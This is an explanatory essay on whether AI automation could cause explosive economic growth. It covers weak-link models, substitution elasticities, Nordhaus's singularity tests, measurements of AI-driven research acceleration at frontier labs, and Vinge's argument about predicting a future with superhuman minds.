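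These are only the immediate effects, because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. Suppose σ is 0.3 and all the cognitive workers move to the remaining human tasks, where they are as productive as the people already there. Labour on those tasks would double, and under the same equation output would rise by about 48%. Higher output would then pay for more machines and buildings. Once capital had grown in proportion to output, output would be about 2.7 times its original level. Spread over 20 years, this one-off gain would add roughly five percentage points to annual growth.

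The result depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured directly for tasks. Jones and Tonetti start from estimates of how easily machines replace workers, which average about 0.3 in one review of many studies and range from 0.4 to 0.7 in others. These estimates should be somewhat higher than σ because they also reflect firms moving tasks from people to machines.

Spending on computers also suggests a low σ. Computers' share of American business income was about 3.7% before the boom of the late 1990s, 4.3% at its height and 3.0% recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. This is good evidence about the computers of the past few decades, which could do only a limited range of tasks.

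### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti divide past TFP growth into the contributions of machines and people to see how weak links have affected it. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving at the task faster than people would have.

For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the calculation goes as follows:

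1. The effective productivity of labour rose by 2.3% a year.
2. Each year, machines took over 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Workers could concentrate on fewer tasks, which with σ at 0.3 raised labour's effective productivity by 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year.
3. That leaves about −0.1% a year for people getting better at a given task and for all other improvements.
4. TFP still rose by 1.2% a year, so machines must account for about 1.3%. Their share of costs was 35%, which means that they improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

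Jones and Tonetti treat 3.6 points as a minimum because they assume that firms automate tasks with above-average labour costs first. This is plausible because machines often do well at things people find difficult, such as long calculations. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of TFP growth since 1950 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task after that year.

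The 1.7% rate in the second step is the weakest part of the calculation. No historical record lists which tasks machines did in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each one had been automated at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. A language model can produce smooth, believable numbers whether or not good evidence exists for them.

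If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and other sources could explain nearly all of TFP growth. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. That draft had machines improving at least five points a year faster than people, compared with 3.6 in the March version.

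### Slow acceleration and late explosion

Jones and Tonetti then build these estimates into a model of future growth. In the model, new ideas improve machines much more than they improve people's work. Machines take over more tasks, output rises, and a fixed share of that output pays for research that produces more ideas. The returns to research, r, are one third, similar to the earlier estimate for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti chose by judgement the rate at which people get better at each task, 0.5% a year.

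In one scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved faster than people by 9.5 percentage points a year. Jones's 2026 talk, which shares the paper's title, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, has newer figures than the paper's March draft.

| | March 2026 draft | May 2026 talk |
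|---|---|---|
| **AI continues the past** | | |
| Growth later this century | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Income compared with the old trend by then | 1.13 times | 1.15 times |
| **All machines improve like computers** | | |
| Growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Income compared with the old trend in 2040 | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |

In the March draft's computer scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even this scenario takes about 40 years to reach that point. It starts with growth of more than 4% a year, about twice the actual trend, so it assumes that a break with the past has already happened.

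Whether growth eventually explodes in the model depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself. They give a rough formula for it:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + θ/(1 − σ)) / yearly growth of output

Here θ is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If the past continues, with output growing by 3% a year, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. If θ is 4%, as in the computer industry, Φ is about 2. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a rate of Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth.

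In the full model, Φ is 0.95 for the scenario that continues the past. With the population growing by 1% a year, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, but only after far more than a century. Small errors could change that outcome completely. By the rough formula, halving θ lowers Φ to 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3%, while raising θ by half brings Φ to 1.4, which means an explosion. In the January draft, Φ was above 1 even when AI merely continued the past. The model therefore doesn't show whether growth will eventually explode. Its prediction of a slow start is more stable, since in every version income stays only modestly above the old trend for decades if automation continues at its historical pace.

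Jones and Tonetti also consider three possibilities for the last few tasks. Machines might eventually do everything, in which case growth would explode. The share of tasks that people do might shrink towards zero without ever reaching it. Or people might always have to do 3% of tasks, which would eventually slow growth to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If AI continues past trends, income follows almost the same path in all three cases for the next 75 years.

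The paths stay together because people still do about 19% of tasks, by ChatGPT's count. If that share fell by 1.7% a year, it would take more than a century to reach 3%. At the computer industry's rate of 4% a year, it would take about 46 years. Automation speeds up in the simulations, so the limit comes sooner, but for decades growth depends on the pace of automation, whether or not the last task can ever be automated.

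Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may still have to do for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring an old building. Jones also points to self-driving cars. They performed well in a US government competition in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving.

### Weak links in research

A low σ would also limit what AI can do for research. Jones and Tonetti describe a 2025 paper in which the economist Benjamin Jones used cost shares to study automating research, and found that bottlenecks may hold back growth even when AI does much of the work. The formula for output shows how strong this effect could be if AI became infinitely productive at some research tasks while people kept doing the others as before. The last column uses an r of 0.35.

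| Share of research costs that AI takes over | σ | Research effort | Eventual level of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 0.5 | 10 times | 2.2 times |

Moving the displaced researchers to the remaining tasks would raise all of these figures. If AI did half the work and σ were 0.5, research effort would quadruple instead of doubling. Tasks that only people can do also cap progress in AI research, unless the share of such tasks shrinks quickly enough.

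Benjamin Jones (2026) argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* that automation could benefit workers because of bottlenecks and changing prices. When machines make everything else plentiful, the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Charles Jones gives the example of radiologists, who do more than read scans. Their numbers and pay have both risen since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them.

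### How fast automation would have to be

Weak links hold back growth only while they last. Steady automation produces growth of about θ/(1 − σ), so for output per person to grow by 30% a year, the human share of tasks would have to shrink at the following rates.

| σ | Yearly fall in the human share of tasks | Time for the share to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% | 3.3 years |
| 0.3 | 18% | 3.8 years |
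| 0.5 | 13% | 5.3 years |
| 0.7 | 8% | 8.8 years |

At the historical rate of 1.7%, the share halves about every 41 years. If σ is 0.3, automation would therefore have to be about ten times as fast as in the past.

Davidson and colleagues, whose model combines AI research with the wider economy, answer the bottleneck argument by arguing that if better AI keeps speeding up automation, θ rises and growth can accelerate without limit, even though every task is essential. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes this as a growth singularity that bottlenecks don't prevent, as long as automation advances fast enough. The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on that condition. AI has advanced very quickly on tasks such as programming, but there is much less evidence about how fast it will learn to care for patients or repair buildings.

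Firms will try to remove weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the same new ideas improve machines at every task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that researchers would concentrate on the bottlenecks, because removing them would be very profitable. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models something similar. Machines need data to learn a task, and when σ is low, investment goes disproportionately to the tasks with the least data, so machines eventually learn every task. If tasks could easily replace each other, investment might instead pile up in the tasks that machines already do well, and automation could stop early. A low σ therefore makes each bottleneck more damaging, but also gives firms a stronger reason to remove it.

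Coey also points out that the model has no separate process by which AI improves itself, and no digital workers whose numbers can grow through investment. The model does let machines do any task people do, so adding digital workers would matter mainly if they became cheaper or better much faster than past machines did. Davidson and colleagues include both features and find much faster growth. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

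Critics dispute Jones and Tonetti's use of past automation rates more than any other part of their work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that AI broke with the past about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. Bayesian Investor predicts that robots will match people at general physical work around the end of this decade, that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040, and that σ will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. A later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper apparently lowers σ to 0.2, which by itself slows growth, but still projects 13% growth by 2040 in its fastest scenario.

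Bayesian Investor expects that the model would also predict much faster growth if it assumed that capable robots arrive this early. The remaining disagreement is therefore about when the robots will arrive rather than about growth theory. The main evidence for the early date is the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete. That trend is much less certain to hold for physical work.

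Other critics think σ could be far higher. *Comment on Barnett 2025* examines a calculation in which AI automates the 34% of tasks that people can do remotely and multiplies the remote workforce by 1,000. Output rises about 300-fold if σ is 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold if σ is 0.5. The value of 10 comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people suddenly began working online. That switch shows little about whether extra software could make up for a shortage of builders, because a teacher who gives a lesson by video is still doing the same task in a different place.

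### Acemoglu's low estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu published a much lower forecast in 2024. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) reports that he expected AI to raise total factor productivity by a total of less than 0.66% over ten years, or under 0.1 percentage points a year.

The estimate uses Hulten's theorem, which says that a small improvement in a task raises TFP by the cost saving on that task times the task's share of GDP. For example, if AI cuts costs by 14.4% on tasks that make up 4.6% of GDP, TFP rises by 0.144 × 0.046, or 0.66%. The theorem is standard, so the result depends almost entirely on how many tasks AI takes over within ten years and how much it saves on each. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of these assumptions and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times the original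 annual rate.

The low figure is reasonable for AI that saves a little money on a small share of tasks. It leaves out new products and faster research, and has little bearing on AI that could do nearly all work. Its inputs are also out of date, because AI has improved a great deal since 2024. A conservative estimate can still be useful because it shows how much has to change before AI has a large effect on growth. Even when AI can do a task, firms also have to find it cheaper and start using it.

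The results of a newer model from the AI company Anthropic depend heavily on these inputs. If AI brings only modest change, it adds less than half a percentage point to annual GDP growth by 2030. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. Most forecasters expect growth much closer to the modest case. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but annual GDP growth of only 2.5%.

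### Regulation and fixed resources

Erdil and Besiroglu, who made the case for growth of 30% a year, weigh nine objections to it. They think most are unlikely to be decisive, but they leave open how strictly governments will regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks will slow production.

Few governments would keep AI out if it meant falling far behind a rival. After ten years of 30% growth, an economy is about 14 times as large, while one growing by 2% a year is 1.2 times as large. But much milder rules could also limit growth because of weak links. Suppose the law required people to do 5% of tasks, such as signing off medical decisions or teaching young children. In a model like Jones and Tonetti's, with σ at 0.3 and people doing 19% of tasks today, unlimited machines could then raise output per person to at most about eight times its present level. Growth of 30% a year would reach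 that limit in around eight years, so these rules would allow explosive growth in the forecaster's sense for a while but would stop it from continuing.

Weak links could also make strict rules on AI more likely. Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers sooner, because damage to one essential link can do great harm. Someone might use AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI has done much for growth. Voters who had seen few of AI's benefits could then turn against it.

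Land and raw materials are harder to deal with, since AI labour cannot create more of them. How soon they would limit growth again depends on σ, which here measures how easily other inputs can replace fixed resources. Suppose fixed resources account for 5% of costs and never become more productive. With unlimited amounts of everything else, output could rise up to 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3, 20-fold if it is 0.5 and about 1,000-fold if it is 0.7. In practice, better technology gets more from each hectare and each tonne of ore, which would raise these limits.

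Energy is a looser limit on growth, because the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much energy as people use. If energy use grew by 30% a year along with output, it would reach that limit in about 35 years. Physical limits therefore rule out centuries of explosive growth, but not several decades of it.

### Building and adopting new technology

Economic growth also depends on how quickly people can build things. At 30% growth, a factory or power station can take longer to finish than the economy takes to double. If construction took no time, machines might reproduce themselves fast enough for output to grow by 30% a year, continuously compounded. In that case, a two-year delay between paying for a new plant and using it would lower growth to about 20%, and a five-year delay would lower it to about 14.5%. AI and robots could probably shorten construction times,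 but they would need to do so early to make much difference to the first years of rapid growth.

Firms also need time to redesign their processes, train their workers and write new software when a major new technology arrives. The International Center for Law & Economics describes the result as a J-curve, in which measured productivity growth slows at first and speeds up once this investment starts to produce results. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. AI could spread faster because it runs on computers that firms already have and might do part of the reorganizing itself. But faster adoption alone wouldn't supply a hospital with robots or change the law on who may prescribe drugs.

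### Demand for human work and missing output

Even if machines could do everything, people might still want other people to provide some things, such as live music, sport or personal care. Suppose customers at first spend 10% of their money on human services, whose supply never changes, and the rest on machine-made products, whose output grows by 30% a year. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is 0.5, the prices of machine-made products fall so fast that people spend a shrinking share of their income on them.

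| Machine output | Time | Share of spending on machine-made goods | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | – | 90% | 27% |
| 10 times as large | 9 years | 47% | 14% |
| 100 times as large | 18 years | 8% | 2.5% |

After 18 years, machines are still producing 30% more each year, but growth has fallen almost to its old rate. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that services such as live music keep getting more expensive compared with goods that machines help to produce. If σ were 1 instead, people would keep spending 90% of their income on machine-made goods, and growth would stay at 27%. New machine-made products might also sustain growth by giving people new reasons to spend. Demand for human work could end explosive growth, but in this example people become several times richer first.

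The example also shows why a large rise in machine output may hardly appear in GDP. A product's weight in GDP falls as people spend less on it, and GDP largely excludes free services. Errors as large as De Long's correction for new and better products could hide a modest effect of AI, but not growth of 30% a year, because statisticians who missed half of that growth would still report 15%.

Gains in health would be easier to miss. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI research will give people several more decades of healthy life. GDP would include the cost of the treatments and any extra work people did, but not the value of living longer.

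## Tests for an approaching explosion in present-day data

Statistics that miss the value of longer lives should still show an explosion in the output of goods and services. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out which changes should come first and looked for them in American data. Acceleration would probably appear earlier inside AI companies, so they are the other place to look.

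### Nordhaus's six tests

In Nordhaus's model, growth accelerates if information capital, such as computers and software, can easily replace people, meaning that σ, here the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, is above 1. As computing gets cheaper, firms then buy so much more of it that its share of their spending rises. Growth speeds up because machines improve faster than people and do more of the work. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation, with constant labour, machines that improve by 10% a year and a σ of 1.25, in which output accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays the same.

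A simplified version shows how this happens. Let s be capital's share of income, and suppose the number of machines always grows as fast as output. Output growth, g, is then s times the sum of the growth in the number of machines and their 10% improvement:

g = s · (g + 10%), so g = 10% · s/(1 − s)

With σ at 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises by 0.2% for each 1% rise in effective machinery per worker. Capital's share, s, then grows by 2% of its own value each year. If it starts at 20%, the economy develops as follows:

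| Years from the start | Capital's share of income | Output growth | Wage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.5% | 2% |
| 46 | 50% | 10% | 8% |
| 66 | 75% | 30% | 24% |

After about 80 years, capital's share reaches 100% and growth becomes infinite. The growth rate in the last row is too high for a real economy. If machines are worth three years of output, annual growth of 30% would require people to invest 90% of output. Wages still rise quickly in this model, even though workers receive a shrinking share of income.

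Nordhaus tested six predictions. As an explosion approaches, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, the price of capital goods should fall faster, and the stock of capital should outgrow output. Capital's share of income should rise towards 100%, and information capital should make up a growing share of all capital. The data contradicted the first four predictions and supported the last two, though both of those trends were slow. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the tests, reports Nordhaus's conclusion that no singularity is likely before 2100.

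The tests are good evidence against the gradual process in Nordhaus's model but weaker evidence against other routes to an explosion. Jones and Tonetti, for example, think σ is well below 1. If so, better machines reduce capital's share of income, while automating new tasks raises it. The two effects can cancel out, so capital's share could stay level for a long time in an economy that eventually explodes. Extrapolating old trends also can't reveal a change that begins only when AI can do new kinds of work.

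### An investment boom without faster productivity

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1% in three months, according to the government's revised estimate (Axios, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Consumer spending and business investment in AI both contributed to the upward revision. The United States has had many quarters this strong without any change in its long-run growth rate.

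A new data centre counts towards GDP while companies are building it, whether or not it ever produces anything useful. Suppose companies raise their yearly spending on data centres by 1% of GDP, and half of the extra money buys imported chips. This directly adds half a percentage point to growth in the year when spending rises. If spending then stays at the higher level, it adds nothing more to growth, and any further boost has to come from what the data centres produce.

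Productivity is a better test because it compares output with hours worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of the range over the past two years and close to the pace of growth in US output per person since 1870.

Some of the 2.1% may also come from the investment boom, since workers with more equipment produce more. If capital per hour of work grew by 3%, and capital receives a third of income, the added capital would explain one percentage point, leaving about 1.1 points for better technology.

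Labour's share of income has moved more clearly in the direction that Nordhaus's model predicts. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. If this continues, 2026 will be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

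Besides income from machines, the other 50.4% includes rents, taxes on production, the earnings of self-employed people and the wear on existing equipment. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so a data-centre boom can lower labour's measured share even if AI replaces no workers. Even if labour's share fell by one percentage point every year, it would take about 25 years to reach a quarter of income, the level at which growth in the simplified model is 30%.

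Current figures still fail Nordhaus's productivity test, but they pass the capital-share test a little more convincingly than before. We can't infer much about the more distant future from these results, because growth paths that end very differently can look alike for decades.

### What AI companies count

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports how often agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. Results vary a lot between kinds of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79%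 of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

Success rates can rise even if the agents don't improve. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones. If researchers increase the routine share of what they delegate from 10% to 65%, the success rate rises from 24% to 46% with the same agents.

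A changing mix of companies can also make revenue seem to accelerate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it.

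Other figures measure how much researchers use the agents. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour shifts per researcher each day. Lines of code and numbers of experiments have also risen, though OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), warns that such counts are hard to interpret. For example, experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot.

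Research requires more than writing code. If a researcher spends 40% of the time writing code and agents make that part instantaneous, projects finish at most 1.67 times as fast, however much code the agents write. At OpenAI, people still do most of the high-level planning, and over the six months to July they intervened at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI thinks overall progress will probably grow more slowly than its measures of activity.

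Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of research and development that AI leads. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while people supervise. For Anthropic's model Claude, this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The measure gives more weight to tasks that would take people longer, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If Claude did that 26% instantly, and people spent the hours they saved on the rest, research would run about 1.35 times as fast.

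### Measuring the models themselves

A company could instead measure how good its models are. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Researchers often convert loss to perplexity, whose natural logarithm is the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, and its loss is about 2.3. Loss has fallen over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

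Loss helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore make its AI much better at research without any change in loss. Loss also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. A curve that flattens as it approaches that floor doesn't prove that useful progress is slowing.

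Kaplan also reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Progress has therefore depended less on enormous training runs than outsiders assumed. But finding better algorithms takes experiments that use computing power, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

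METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses whether progress has sped up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

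This is much better evidence of faster progress than task success or code volume, but the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the data include other companies' models. Improvement on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier research. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

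### Progress with constant computing power and staff

Progress at an AI company can speed up because AI does more of the research or because the company adds computing power and staff. A software intelligence explosion would have to continue through the first cause alone, so the evidence for one would be progress that keeps accelerating while computing power and staff stay constant.

No leading company has kept its computing power and staff constant, so researchers have to correct for growth in these inputs. If the inputs grow m-fold in a year, the idea production function implies that this growth alone speeds up progress by a factor of m^λ. If progress is twice as fast at the end of the year as at the start, dividing 2 by m^λ gives a rough estimate of how the pace would have changed without the extra inputs.

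| Growth of computing power and staff | Pace without it if λ = 0.3 | Pace without it if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.6 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast |
| 3-fold | 1.4 times as fast | About the same |
| 4-fold | 1.3 times as fast | 13% slower |

The same observed doubling can therefore reflect either acceleration from better AI or a slowdown hidden by extra resources. To tell which, we need to know λ and how fast the inputs grew. Companies mostly keep input growth secret, and λ is hard to separate from β using past data.

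METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the company also needs chips for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more computing power for them, and this extra computing power accounts for part of the speed-up. Tadepalli uses a model in which

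software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 · computing power^0.45

A 1.9-fold speed-up could then come from AI raising effective research labour 3.2-fold with no extra computing power, or from a 1.8-fold rise in labour and a doubling of computing power. In the second case, AI would account for only about half of the speed-up. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%. A software intelligence explosion has to continue without extra chips, so their contribution should not be credited to AI here, even if Anthropic bought them because of AI.

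In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them to hold that part of the research process constant. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. AI's efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

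Better coding can't explain that improvement, because the coding agent stayed the same. In Tadepalli's equation, getting 2.3 times as much from each chip used for experiments would make progress about 45% faster. The result weakens the argument that a shortage of computing power will soon cancel out the benefits of AI researchers. But *TasteVal* has only eight tasks, and they stay equally hard as models improve, whereas in real research each discovery may make the next one harder. It therefore measures how quickly AI is getting better at research, but not whether this is fast enough to overcome β.

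A direct test would be to hold one research group's staff and computing power constant while it adopts several new generations of AI. If each doubling of software efficiency came sooner than the last, that would be evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. A single speed-up would not be enough, because handing work to agents for the first time can bring a one-off gain.

Accidental experiments are hard to find because researchers adapt. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August, the computing power going to that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of that drop.

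The output of such a test would also be hard to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. Present data can't show whether AI progress would keep accelerating if computing power and staff stayed constant. The question would be much easier to answer if companies regularly published their research computing power and staff numbers, along with a stable measure of software efficiency.

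### Results that should change people's minds

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Part of Naam's case was that AI progress showed no signs of acceleration. METR's estimate, published in November, is evidence against that part, but not against the claim that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Steady progress with constant resources would contradict this claim, and repeated speed-ups would contradict it more clearly. Naam accepts that the forecast could be wrong and asks for better data.

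Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI rather than extra computing power or other inputs. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), separately judged it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

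A company could cross such a threshold with an r well below 1 and then slow down. But Cotra also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If AI does much more of the research by late 2027 and progress is still only about twice as fast as before, that extrapolation will have failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If large increases in AI research labour brought little extra progress, that would be evidence of such a bottleneck.

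A few more years of 2% productivity growth in the wider economy would count against forecasts of an early takeoff. They would count much less against Erdil and Besiroglu, whose argument for explosive growth applies once AI can do most or all human work. Stronger evidence against their view would be a decade of growth below 5% even though AI and robots could do nearly all work cheaply and people were free to use them. Jones and Tonetti's expectation of a slow start could be tested sooner. Several years of productivity growth above 5%, mostly from better technology rather than extra equipment, would be strong evidence against it.

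## Whether the future beyond superhuman AI can be predicted

A growth forecast can fail because it uses the wrong value of r. The event horizon view implies that correcting r would not help, because all forecasts fail once minds smarter than humans are at work. If that is right, a forecast of 30% growth is no better than a forecast of 2%, and no evidence collected beforehand could support one over the other.

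### Vinge's argument step by step

Vinge met the problem as a writer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about AI, quotes Vinge's account of trying to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied that Vinge couldn't write this story and "neither can anyone else". In the strong form that Yudkowsky gives it, the argument has five steps:

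1. Technology will produce minds smarter than any human.
2. Anyone who could predict what such a mind will do could do the same things, and so would be at least as smart.
3. Humans are not that smart, so they can't predict what it will do.
4. What happens in the world will then depend on what these minds do.
5. Therefore nobody can predict the future after they arrive.

The second step holds for exact predictions, as Yudkowsky's example of Deep Blue showed. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that people who write a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

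The argument's weak point is its last step, which assumes that if we can't predict what a mind will do, we can't predict what will come of it. Vinge himself goes against this assumption in his essay when he guesses that strongly superhuman minds would exchange information much faster than speech allows, and that they could copy and merge parts of themselves.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

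An observer who can guess a strong chess program's next move one time in three has about a 1 in 10^19 chance of guessing 40 moves in a row. But a player rated 800 Elo points above an opponent scores 99% on average, so an observer who knows only the ratings can be almost certain who will win.

Arbital separates the two kinds of prediction with an imaginary player, RandomBlue. In each position, the observer gives every legal move a probability of being Deep Blue's choice, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The observer's forecast for the next move is then the same for both players, but the forecast for the game's result is very different, because an unexpected move by Deep Blue is probably better than the observer realizes, while one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

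Observers can predict that Deep Blue will win because they know what it is trying to achieve and that its opponent is weaker. They couldn't predict the winner between two equally strong programs. The game also has fixed rules. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Superhuman AI in the real world would not be confined to a board, and people might not know its goals.

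Some predictions are possible even about a future beyond superhuman AI. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could infer that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for, because energy is useful for almost any goal.

### Which economic quantities resemble the result

| Question about an economy with superhuman AI | Closer to | Reason |
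|---|---|---|
| Which inventions will AI make, and in what order? | The moves | Describing an invention exactly is much of the work of inventing it |
| Which firms and occupations will do well? | The moves | The answer depends on particular inventions |
| Will firms use AI for a task it does at a tenth of the cost? | The result | Firms want lower costs, whatever method the AI uses |
| Will AI systems use more energy and chips? | The result | Both help with almost any goal |
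| How fast will total output grow? | Partly the result | Saving, automation and resources limit growth, but so do political decisions |
| Will people receive much of the output? | The result only if AI's goals are known | The answer depends on who controls the AI and what it aims at |

Total output can be predictable because it adds up many separate events, even though nobody aims for a particular growth rate the way a chess player aims to win. Somebody in 1900 could not have listed the inventions of the twentieth century, but could have forecast American income per person fairly well by assuming growth of 2% a year. Those inventors were all human, so the example supports the method more than it supports any particular forecast about AI.

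### Infinity, uncertainty and unpredictability

People use "singularity" to mean three different things: an equation that reaches infinity, a very wide range of possible outcomes, and a future that nobody could predict even in principle.

An infinity marks the point where one model fails. World population did not become unpredictable when von Foerster's date passed in November 2026.

A forecaster can express wide uncertainty as a range, as Roodman did for world output, and narrow the range by measuring r or σ better. If the future were unpredictable in principle, no measurement or model could help, even in forecasting broad quantities such as output.

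Growth models can't prove that the future beyond superhuman AI is unpredictable in principle. They can produce infinities and wide ranges, but these results are themselves predictions that depend on the models' assumptions. A result such as infinite output proves at most that those assumptions break down, and a better model might still work.

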